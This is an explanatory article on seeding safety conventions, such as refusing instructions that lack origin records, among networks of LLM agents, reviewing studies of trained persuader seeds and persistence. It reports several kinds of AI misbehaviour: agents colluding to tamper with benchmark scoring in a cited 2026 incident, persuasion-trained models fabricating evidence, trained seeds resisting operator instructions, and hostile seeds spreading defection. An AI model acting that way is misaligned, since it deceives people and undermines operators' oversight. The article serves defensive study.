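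Suppose a seed that argues has as much effect as two ordinary adopters. In the network of six agents from two firms, where each agent needs two adopting neighbours, seeding A1 alone would then convert A2, A3 and B1 in the first round. B2 observes A2 and B1, and B3 observes A3 and B1, so both would adopt in the second round, and the network would need only one seed instead of two silent ones. The second round still depends on ordinary adopters, which may argue badly or not at all. A seeder should therefore measure separate adoption curves for neighbours that argue and neighbours that only act.

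### One trained agent in a team of five

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to argue for cooperation and placed it among unmodified agents. Two teams of five play ten rounds, and each round a team either cooperates or defects. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the rounds count three, five and ten times as much. Before each choice, team members speak in turn to their whole team. Then they all vote at once, and the majority decides.

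A team always scores more by defecting, but the combined score is highest when both teams cooperate. According to the paper, the opposing team defected in every round of the main experiments. In an ordinary round against a defecting team, the seed's team scores 3 points less if it cooperates, but the combined score rises from −6 to 0.

To create training data, Hsing and colleagues had a larger model, Kimi-K2, write about 300,000 example responses from 10,000 simulated games. The games used five scenarios, including vaccine sharing and climate funding. Each response had to analyse the state of the game, engage with earlier speakers, argue from the welfare of both teams and recommend cooperation even after the other team had exploited the speaker's team. Hsing and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on these responses, adjusting its weights so that it would produce similar ones. They chose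 this model because it had the lowest average score of the seven they compared.

In three new scenarios (an abstract version of the game, a trade dispute and a shared computing cluster), teams of unmodified Qwen3-14B agents cooperated in 24.8 percent of rounds. Replacing one of those agents with a trained seed raised cooperation to 62.2 percent.

In the trade and computing scenarios, the agents' instructions made the combined result of both sides their main objective, so the seed was arguing for something its teammates had already been told to pursue. It may be harder to argue for a safety convention that conflicts with an agent's task.

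### How much the seed's own vote explains

The cooperation rate measures the team's decisions, which include the seed's vote. Suppose each of five members votes to cooperate with probability 0.358, independently of the others. The team then cooperates in about 25 percent of rounds. If one member always votes to cooperate, the team needs only two votes from the other four, and its rate rises to 45 percent even if those four are no more likely to cooperate than before.

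Hsing and colleagues also placed Qwen seeds among Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B agents. The table shows the same calculation for all three models, with rates averaged over the test scenarios.

| Teammates | No seed | One seed that influences nobody (calculated) | One seed (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 45% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 80% | 92% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 41% | 61% | 66% |

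Teammates who hear one another don't vote independently, so the seed's own vote probably contributed less than the calculation suggests. But persuasion could still explain little of the Mistral result. Teams with three or more seeds provide even weaker evidence of persuasion, because the seeds can outvote everyone else.

The votes of unmodified Qwen agents are more direct evidence of influence. After the agents heard one seed's arguments, 61 votes moved towards cooperation and 28 moved away from it. Some of these votes might have moved even in a discussion without a seed.

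A second experiment raises doubts about the main result. Hsing and colleagues repeated the trade and computing scenarios five times each with teams of different sizes. In teams of five, one seed raised cooperation only from 32 to 36 percent in the trade scenario and from 78 to 80 percent in the computing scenario. The paper's main figures show a much larger effect and have different baselines.

Larger teams responded much more strongly. Teams of 10 and 15 cooperated in 40 to 60 percent of rounds without seeds, and in 98 to 100 percent when 20 percent of their members were seeds. (The text gives the 20 percent figure, but the table could be read as showing a single seed.) By the calculation above, the votes of two seeds in a team of ten would raise cooperation only to about 67 percent, so this result is the study's best evidence that seeds influence their teammates.

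### Arguing or only acting

Hsing and colleagues then muted the seeds, so that they could announce their votes but not give reasons. With one seed, cooperation fell from 62 to 38 percent. They conclude that cooperation spreads through argument rather than the seed's presence or example.

The results with more seeds complicate this conclusion. When four of the five team members were muted seeds, the team cooperated only half the time. The four seeds could have secured cooperation in every round by voting for it, so at least two of them must have voted to defect in about half the rounds. Perhaps writing out an argument helps the model keep to its own position. Muting may therefore have reduced cooperation partly by changing how the seeds voted, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of their arguments on others.

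Seeds can also succeed without arguing. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) placed seeds in groups of ten that played a public-goods game. Each agent decides how much of its wealth to put into a common pool, which the game triples and divides equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each agent does better by keeping its money. The seeds were simple programs that always contributed everything, and the other agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Without seeds, the share of wealth that agents contributed fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Not counting the seeds' own contributions, one silent seed almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a rise of about 1 point a round.

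The seeds also encouraged some free-riding, as the other agents gave less relative to what they expected the group to give. The seeds' effect generally did not carry over to a new game without them.

If agents benefit from doing the same thing, a brief signal may be enough to get them to cooperate. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that short, non-binding messages raised cooperation from 0 to 96.7 percent in the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating gives the best payoff if the others cooperate too. A convention resembles the stag hunt more than Hsing and colleagues' game, where defecting always gives a higher payoff. Arguments may therefore matter less once a convention is common enough that agents benefit from following it.

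Example can also spread behavior the seeder doesn't want. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, let ten copies of a small Qwen model see one another's past actions but not exchange messages. What the agents saw influenced their next actions in all six games tested. When the individually attractive choice also served the group, seeing more helped or made no difference. But in a public-goods game, seeing more spread free-riding, and the group did best when agents saw no individual actions. Hu and colleagues found the opposite in their public-goods game, where showing each agent's contribution slowed the decline about as much as one seed did. The effect of visibility may therefore depend on the model or the details of the game.

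Cautious agents may ignore a seed that argues for the origin-record convention, because a message urging agents to change which instructions they accept looks much like the prompt injection the convention is meant to stop. When the seed refuses an instruction, it could instead explain why to the agent that sent it, in a place where other agents can read the explanation.

### Broadcast discussion or one-to-one contact

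In the team game, each seed speaks to all its teammates in every round. Hsing and colleagues also tested one-to-one contact in Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents move around a grid and need both sugar and spice to survive. Neighbouring agents talk, propose a trade, and then honour or break the agreement.

The best-known Sugarscape result compares a population of 100 agents that all had the seed's training with a population of 100 unmodified agents. Both populations had instructions to exploit others. The trained population completed 91.5 percent of its trades, and the unmodified one completed 21.6 percent. This shows that the training carries over to a different task, but it can't show cooperation spreading from seeds to other agents, because neither population contained both trained and unmodified agents.

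In a separate experiment, Hsing and colleagues placed trained agents with altruistic instructions among unmodified agents with neutral ones. The table gives the percentage of trades completed.

| Share of seeds | Seed with unmodified agent | Two unmodified agents, whole run | Two unmodified agents, steps 61–80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 34.8 | 17.9 |
| 20% | 82.9 | 34.5 | 9.7 |
| 40% | 78.4 | 30.2 | 30.0 |
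| 50% | 76.1 | 38.2 | 55.3 |

Unmodified agents traded well with seeds whatever the share of seeds in the population, but their trades with one another improved little until seeds made up half of it. Even then, the gain over the whole run was only 3.4 points. The gain was much larger late in the run, but those figures may come from an unusual group of survivors, since three-quarters of the agents in the unseeded population starved.

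Hsing and colleagues suggest that agents whose early trades fail become distrustful before they meet enough seeds. If 20 percent of agents are seeds and partners are chosen at random, there is only a 6 percent chance that most of an agent's first five partners are seeds. The chance rises to 50 percent if half of the agents are seeds. A seeder limited to one-to-one contact might therefore do better to concentrate the seeds in one team, so that the team's other members meet them early and often.

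The type of contact may account for only part of the gap between 20 percent for broadcast and 50 percent for one-to-one contact, because the tasks differ and the figures measure different things. The 20 percent figure covers team decisions in which the seeds vote, while the 50 percent figure covers only trades between unmodified agents.

A wide audience also doesn't guarantee attention. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* placed one persuader at the most-followed position in each of five small networks. In the four sparser networks, 69 to 83 percent of agents moved towards its view, but in the densest only 22 to 52 percent did, depending on the model. Each agent saw a limited feed, so the persuader's posts probably had more competition in the dense network. When a second persuader with the opposite view was added, agents ended up close to their model's opinion before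 any discussion. A seed may therefore struggle if another agent is arguing against the convention, unless the model already leans towards it.

### Fine-tuning or prompting

Prompting is cheaper than fine-tuning and easier to reverse, but it worked less well in Hsing and colleagues' main comparison. Qwen3-14B agents with a cooperative prompt raised cooperation less than trained seeds did, no matter how many there were. Kimi-K2 had written the training examples, but it also did worse than the trained seed, even with the cooperative prompt. Gemini-3.1-Pro with that prompt did better than the trained seed, however, so a seeder with access to a strong model may not need to train anything.

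The comparison may also underestimate prompting. The cooperative prompt printed in the paper contains instructions to value everyone's welfare equally and to accept being exploited rather than exploit others, but none to persuade teammates. Persuasion was an explicit requirement for the training examples. A fairer test would also prompt the untrained model to answer objections and build on earlier speakers' points.

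Other work suggests that training can still help. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), trained persuaders clearly outperformed prompted ones, including against models not used in training. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that training against varied listeners made small models more robust persuaders, which then outperformed GPT-5-mini. These listeners were mathematical models of how people update their beliefs, so the result may not transfer to AI agents.

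Training may also make a seed more dependable. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025) cites evidence that agents don't reliably keep to personas set by a prompt when they interact with others. In Sugarscape, the trained agents kept trading fairly despite instructions to exploit others. Such resistance protects a seed against a careless edit to its prompt, but an operator may not want an agent that resists its instructions.

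Training a seed only to persuade can teach it to fabricate evidence. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models solely for changing a listener's beliefs, and the models came to fabricate evidence more than four times as often as before. Combining guidance on honest persuasion with penalties for misconduct gave the best balance between persuasiveness and good behaviour. Hsing and colleagues' method avoids this incentive because the seed imitates selected examples instead of earning a reward for each listener it converts. A seeder should still check a seed's arguments for false claims, since a convention spread through fabricated evidence could lose support once agents or their operators discover the fabrication.

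### Testing seeds on other models

A seed that persuades one model may have no effect on another. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) tested persuasion between several recent models. Gemini 3.1's estimated influence on Gemma 4-31B was strongly positive in two experiments and negative in a third. In that third experiment, Gemini had no measurable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 Mini.

A seed does not always have to run on the same model as its neighbours. Among Llama agents, one Qwen seed raised cooperation from 65 to 92 percent, and a Llama seed trained the same way raised it from 63 to 97 percent. This fits Laustsen and colleagues' finding that the model being persuaded matters more than the model trying to persuade it. A seeder can therefore start with one good seed and test it on each model that has to adopt the convention.

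No one appears to have independently replicated Hsing and colleagues' results. *Alignment Propagation* (Zheng, Hsing and colleagues) reports nearly the same figures, but it is an earlier version of the same study. Hu and colleagues' silent seeds provide separate evidence that a committed minority can improve other agents' behaviour, though in a different game and without persuasion.

Neither study tested a safety rule, so a seeder needs a pilot with the actual convention. For origin records, the pilot could give teams of ten agents a shared task in which some instructions lack a record and refusing them may delay the work. In some teams, one agent would refuse these instructions silently, refuse with reasons after prompting, or refuse with reasons after fine-tuning. Other teams would have an ordinary agent in that position. The seeder would then compare how often the other nine agents refuse,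 and repeat the test for each model in the population.

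## Checking that the convention lasts

A pilot with the seeds in place can't show whether the convention would last without them. An operator may retire a seed, edit its prompt or move it to a new model, and the agents it converted may then return to the old practice. Target set selection doesn't account for this because it treats adoption as permanent.

### When every agent reconsiders

In the reversible version of the threshold model, every agent, including the initial adopters, chooses again in each round. An agent follows the convention if at least its threshold number of neighbours did so in the previous round, and otherwise uses the old practice.

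Suppose agents A, B, C and D form a ring and each observes its two neighbors. The same initial adopters can convert the ring under one rule but not under another.

| Thresholds | Initial adopters | If adopters never go back | If every agent reconsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All one | A and B | C and D join | C and D join |
| All two | A and C | B and D join | B and D, then A and C, and so on for ever |
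| One for C, two for the others | A and B | C joins, then D | Only C, then nobody |

When all thresholds are two, A and C convert B and D in the first round. But A and C go back to the old practice in that same round, because each had two neighbours using it, and the two pairs then swap practices every round. Two of the four agents always follow the convention, so a seeder who only counts followers would report a stable 50 percent. The seeder has to track individual agents to notice the switching.

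When C's threshold is one, C adopts the convention because B has. A and B each see only one adopter, so they drop the convention. That leaves C as the only adopter, and C then drops it too.

Both failures disappear if the initial adopters stay committed until the others have joined. All four agents then have two neighbours that follow the convention, so the seeder can release the seeds and nobody goes back. *Minimum Target Sets in Non-Progressive Threshold Models* (Soltani, Zehmakan and Hushmandi, 2023) shows how far this can reduce the number of initial adopters needed. For example, a group might have a coordinator and 99 workers, where the workers observe only the coordinator and the coordinator needs 50 workers to follow the convention before it does. If every agent reconsiders, seeding only the coordinator for one round fails, because it goes back just as the workers adopt. The seeder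 would need at least 51 initial adopters, the coordinator and 50 workers. But holding the coordinator alone to the convention for a second round converts everyone. Real agents don't act in step, so a seeder should hold each seed until all its observers have had time to respond.

Reversible adoption still makes seeding harder in general. If agents have at most ten neighbours and adopt only when a strict majority of them have, the bound of Soltani and colleagues implies that converting 1,000 agents takes at least 182 interventions, counting each additional round a seed is held as another intervention. The earlier bound, for agents that never abandon the convention, was 91 seeds. Chen's limit on efficient approximation also applies when adoption is reversible.

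Agents might instead have inertia and keep their current practice unless enough neighbours do the opposite. *Minimum Conversion Sets of f-reversible Processes on Paths* (Turau, 2026) studies this rule for agents in a line and proves that at least half of them must start as adopters, whatever their thresholds. A single seed would convert the line if adopters never went back and every threshold were one, so inertia does not replace committed seeds.

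### What happened after the seeds left

Only experiments can show whether language-model agents abandon a convention after adopting it. Banerjee and Moghaddas simulated 30 agents, raising the share of permanent believers from zero to 40 percent and then lowering it back to zero. The other agents could drop the claim as well as accept it, but once the population had reached consensus, it stayed there even with no permanent believers left.

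Banerjee and Moghaddas measure the gap between the rising and falling paths as an area, which was 0.067 for a forecast of 22°C, 0.096 for 35°C and 0.252 for 45°C. All three forecasts stayed at full adoption on the falling path, so the agents did not hold the implausible 45°C forecast more firmly than the others. Its gap was wider because it needed more permanent believers to become established. A convention that agents are slow to accept may therefore still last once they accept it.

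The wording of the prompt probably helped. An agent that had accepted the forecast read "You currently believe this claim" and the number of peers that still believed it, then had to answer MAINTAIN or ABANDON. This wording gives the agent a reason to be consistent that a deployed agent may lack, for example if it starts each session with an empty memory.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, by De Marzo and colleagues, covers nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In each step, one of 50 agents reads a list of the others' opinions and picks which opinion to support. The agent has no memory and does not see its own previous opinion, so an opinion can persist only because the others hold it.

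Populations did not always stay converted after the committed agents left. On a question about gender, 35 committed agents moved 50 Gemma 3 27B agents to the opinion they normally leaned against, and the 50 kept that opinion after the committed agents left. On a question about energy, 225 committed agents produced no lasting change, and the population returned to favouring renewables.

De Marzo and colleagues explain the difference with two numbers. Let m be the share of agents that support an opinion minus the share that oppose it. An agent then supports the opinion with probability

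½ × (1 + tanh(β(m + h))),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning, which is negative if they lean against the opinion. A population can keep an opinion it leans against only if β is greater than 1 and the size of h is less than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh(√(1 − 1/β)).

If β is 2, this limit is about 0.27. If agents lean against the origin-record convention with h = −0.1, about 96.5 percent of them in the model would keep following it after the seeds left. If h were −0.3, the convention would collapse once the seeds left, however many there had been.

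The limit correctly separated lasting from temporary opinions in simulations that started with 95 percent of agents holding the opinion they leaned against. More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60 percent for a small Gemini model and 30 percent for GPT-5-mini. Persistence is common but depends on both the model and the question, so anyone seeding a convention has to test for it.

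Hsing and colleagues found only partial persistence. They waited until teams of five were cooperating reliably, then replaced the trained seeds with unmodified agents.

| Seeds replaced | Cooperation before | Cooperation after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 92.6% | 64.3% | −28.3 |
| Two | 98.1% | 69.0% | −29.1 |
| Three | 100% | 82.5% | −17.5 |

Even the lowest figure after the change is far above the 24.8 percent for teams that never had a seed. But this comparison overstates the result, because that baseline covers only the test scenarios, while the replacement experiment also used scenarios from the training data, where unmodified agents may behave differently. Cooperation lasted almost perfectly in stories about a pandemic and about AI safety research, and fell more steeply in the abstract game and a story about an election. The new agents could also see the results of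 earlier rounds. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that these agents may have been responding to this record, and that a fresh game would better test whether the teammates had really changed.

### Why the results differ

Incentives are part of the answer. Teams lose points by cooperating in Hsing and colleagues' game, so cooperation may need someone to keep arguing for it. The agents in the other two studies gained nothing from either choice and could follow the majority. A convention should be easier to sustain than cooperation in Hsing and colleagues' game, because agents benefit from sharing it. This advantage shrinks if refusing an instruction often means failing a task.

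The studies also withdrew the seeds in different ways. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's fixed population of 30, the permanent believers apparently became ordinary believers. De Marzo and colleagues removed the committed agents, leaving 50 agents that already agreed. Hsing and colleagues brought in newcomers with no history of cooperating, which is a harder test.

The ring of four shows why newcomers matter. Suppose all thresholds are two and everyone follows the convention. Turning A from a committed agent into an ordinary one changes nothing. But if a newcomer that uses the old practice replaces A, then B and D each have only one neighbour left that follows the convention, and both return to the old practice when they next reconsider. In the network of six agents from two firms, each agent has three neighbours and needs two that follow the convention, so the same replacement does no harm, and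 the newcomer soon adopts the convention. Replacing both seeds, A1 and B2, would leave A2 and B1 one neighbour short of their thresholds.

A seeder can calculate each agent's margin by subtracting its threshold from the number of its neighbours that follow the convention. An agent with a margin of zero can abandon the convention if even one of those neighbours does. Giving such agents extra links or a permanently seeded neighbour may protect the convention better than adding seeds elsewhere.

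### Seeds for harmful behaviour

Someone who wants agents to behave badly can use the same methods. Hsing and colleagues repeated their training with arguments for defection and placed one seed trained this way among Llama-3.1-8B agents. Cooperation fell from 62 to 13 percent. By the earlier calculation for independent votes, the seed's vote alone would have lowered cooperation to about 42 percent, so its arguments probably caused much of the drop.

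Agents can also coordinate on harmful behaviour in practice. Passaro and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents collaborated to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark they were working on, which led to a successful cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

Persistence reduces the resources needed for such an attack, because the attacker can withdraw the harmful agents once the others have changed. Testing agents individually may then miss the problem, because each agent still gives the acceptable answer on its own. De Marzo and colleagues also note that agents respond to the opinions they see, so a small group that posts a lot can have the effect of a much larger one.

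The seeds are an obvious target for attack, because anyone who can edit the instructions of a few well-placed ones can turn them against the convention. Operators should restrict who can edit those instructions and log every change.

### Easier to overturn than to establish

The number of seeds that established a convention is a poor guide to how many hostile agents could overturn it. In the example with β = 2 and h = −0.1, De Marzo and colleagues' model implies that a seeder needs about 28 committed agents for every 100 ordinary ones to establish the convention. An attacker would need only about 11 per 100 to restore the old practice, because the ordinary agents already favor it.

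The gap can be much larger. *Indirect tipping*, which Flint and colleagues published in September 2026, measures the critical mass for every pairing of eight emotion words in the naming game. In one pairing, 3 percent of a population of DeepSeek agents could replace the first word with the second, but the reverse change took more than 63 percent. In another, the two figures were 21 and 29 percent. Some changes were impossible with any number of committed agents.

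A convention that resists a direct challenge may still give way in steps. For example, agents that refuse instructions that lack a record might resist a return to accepting everything. But they might carry out such instructions with a warning attached, and later drop the warning. *Indirect tipping* finds that going through an intermediate convention sometimes requires fewer committed agents than a direct change, and occasionally makes an otherwise impossible change possible. Fewer than 10 percent of routes with one intermediate step reduced the total number of committed agents. A third option can also make a direct change easier just by being available.

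These words had equal payoffs, whereas a safety convention and its alternatives do not. The results still give a seeder reason to test the convention against weaker versions of itself as well as against the old practice. A seeder could also use a weaker version as an intermediate step, first getting agents to warn about missing records and then to refuse, but the agents might settle permanently on warnings.

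Removing seeds too early carries a similar risk. When three words were available, the population often finished the change after the committed agents stopped early, but in 3 to 13 percent of cases the third word won instead.

### Four checks

The seeder should run these checks on a trial copy of the population, because removing seeds from a live system could leave it unprotected. A second copy that never had seeds shows what the agents would do without seeding.

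The first check is to remove the seeds once adoption has stopped rising. In some trials the seeder should give them back their ordinary instructions, and in others replace them with newcomers. Some trials should also delete the record of past refusals, so that agents can't continue a visible pattern. If adoption falls, the seeder can run another trial with no seeds and every agent already following the convention, to find out whether the seeds had converted too few agents or the convention can't sustain itself. More seeds may solve the problem if the convention lasts in that trial, but more temporary seeds won't help if it decays even from full adoption.

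Next, the seeder adds more and more agents committed to the old practice until the convention fails. The seeder should place them where they can do the most damage, usually at the hubs, and have some of them argue or post often. The seeder can then compare the number it took with the number an outsider could realistically add. On a platform where anyone can register agents in bulk, such as Moltbook, no critical mass is large enough to be safe.

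The age of the convention may affect the result. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, had twelve agents play a public-goods game in groups of four, then replaced four of them with agents that thought half the usual contribution was appropriate. When the replacement came after 20 rounds, the newcomers and the others were contributing almost the same amount five rounds later, but when it came after ten, some of the gap remained. The newcomers could change their minds, so this was a milder test than one with committed opponents. A seeder should still repeat the test over time instead of relying on one early result.

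The third check comes after every change to a model, a standing prompt or the network. The seeder measures the adoption curve again, along with a retention curve, which gives the probability that an agent keeps following the convention when m of its k neighbours do. The most important point on the retention curve is m = k, where all the agent's neighbours follow the convention. If an agent never lapses in 300 independent trials at that point, its lapse rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Updates rarely reach every agent at once, so the seeder should also test a mixture of old and new versions. *Indirect tipping* warns that a change in the mix of models can create new weaknesses in the population.

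Finally, the seeder compares what agents do with what they say they should do. To measure what they do, the seeder sends harmless instructions without records through the agents' normal work and counts refusals, including when refusing delays a task. An agent that attaches an empty or invalid record should count as breaking the convention. To measure what they say, the seeder asks separate copies of the agents whether an agent ought to refuse such instructions.

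Muralidharan and colleagues show why both measurements are necessary. They asked agents how much one ought to contribute and compared the answers with later contributions. In the next round, Mistral-7B agents closed about two-thirds of the gap between their contribution and the amount they had named, other things being equal. GPT-4o-mini agents showed no clear movement towards theirs, although a quarter of their answers named no amount. Asking also raised average contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of 10, depending on the model, as the answers went into later prompts. Questioning separate copies of the agents avoids this.

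| Check | Reseed if | Have the platform enforce a rule if |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the seeds | Adoption falls, but the convention lasts when everyone starts with it | It decays even when everyone starts with it |
| Add agents committed to the old practice | Keeping more permanent seeds makes the convention strong enough to resist a realistic attack | No affordable number of seeds does, or outsiders can add agents without limit |
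| Retest after an update | Agents adopt less readily but keep the convention once their neighbours follow it | Agents often drop it even when all their neighbours follow it |
| Compare action with endorsement | Agents follow the convention without endorsing it | Agents endorse it but break it when refusing costs them a task |

Agents that follow the convention without endorsing it may only be copying their neighbours, so seeds that explain their refusals could help the convention last. Agents that endorse the convention but break it under pressure don't need more persuasion. The alternative to a rule is to make refusing easier for them, for example by giving them a quick way to request a missing record.

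For origin records, the system that delivers messages could reject any instruction without a valid record, so no agent has to decide whether to refuse. This requires someone to control that system. On public infrastructure with no central authority, each operator can still apply the rule to messages that reach its own agents.

A rule may be necessary even when the convention passes every check. If 96.5 percent of agents follow the convention, an attacker who sends a forged instruction to 1,000 agents can still expect about 35 to carry it out, which is probably too many if the agents handle payments.
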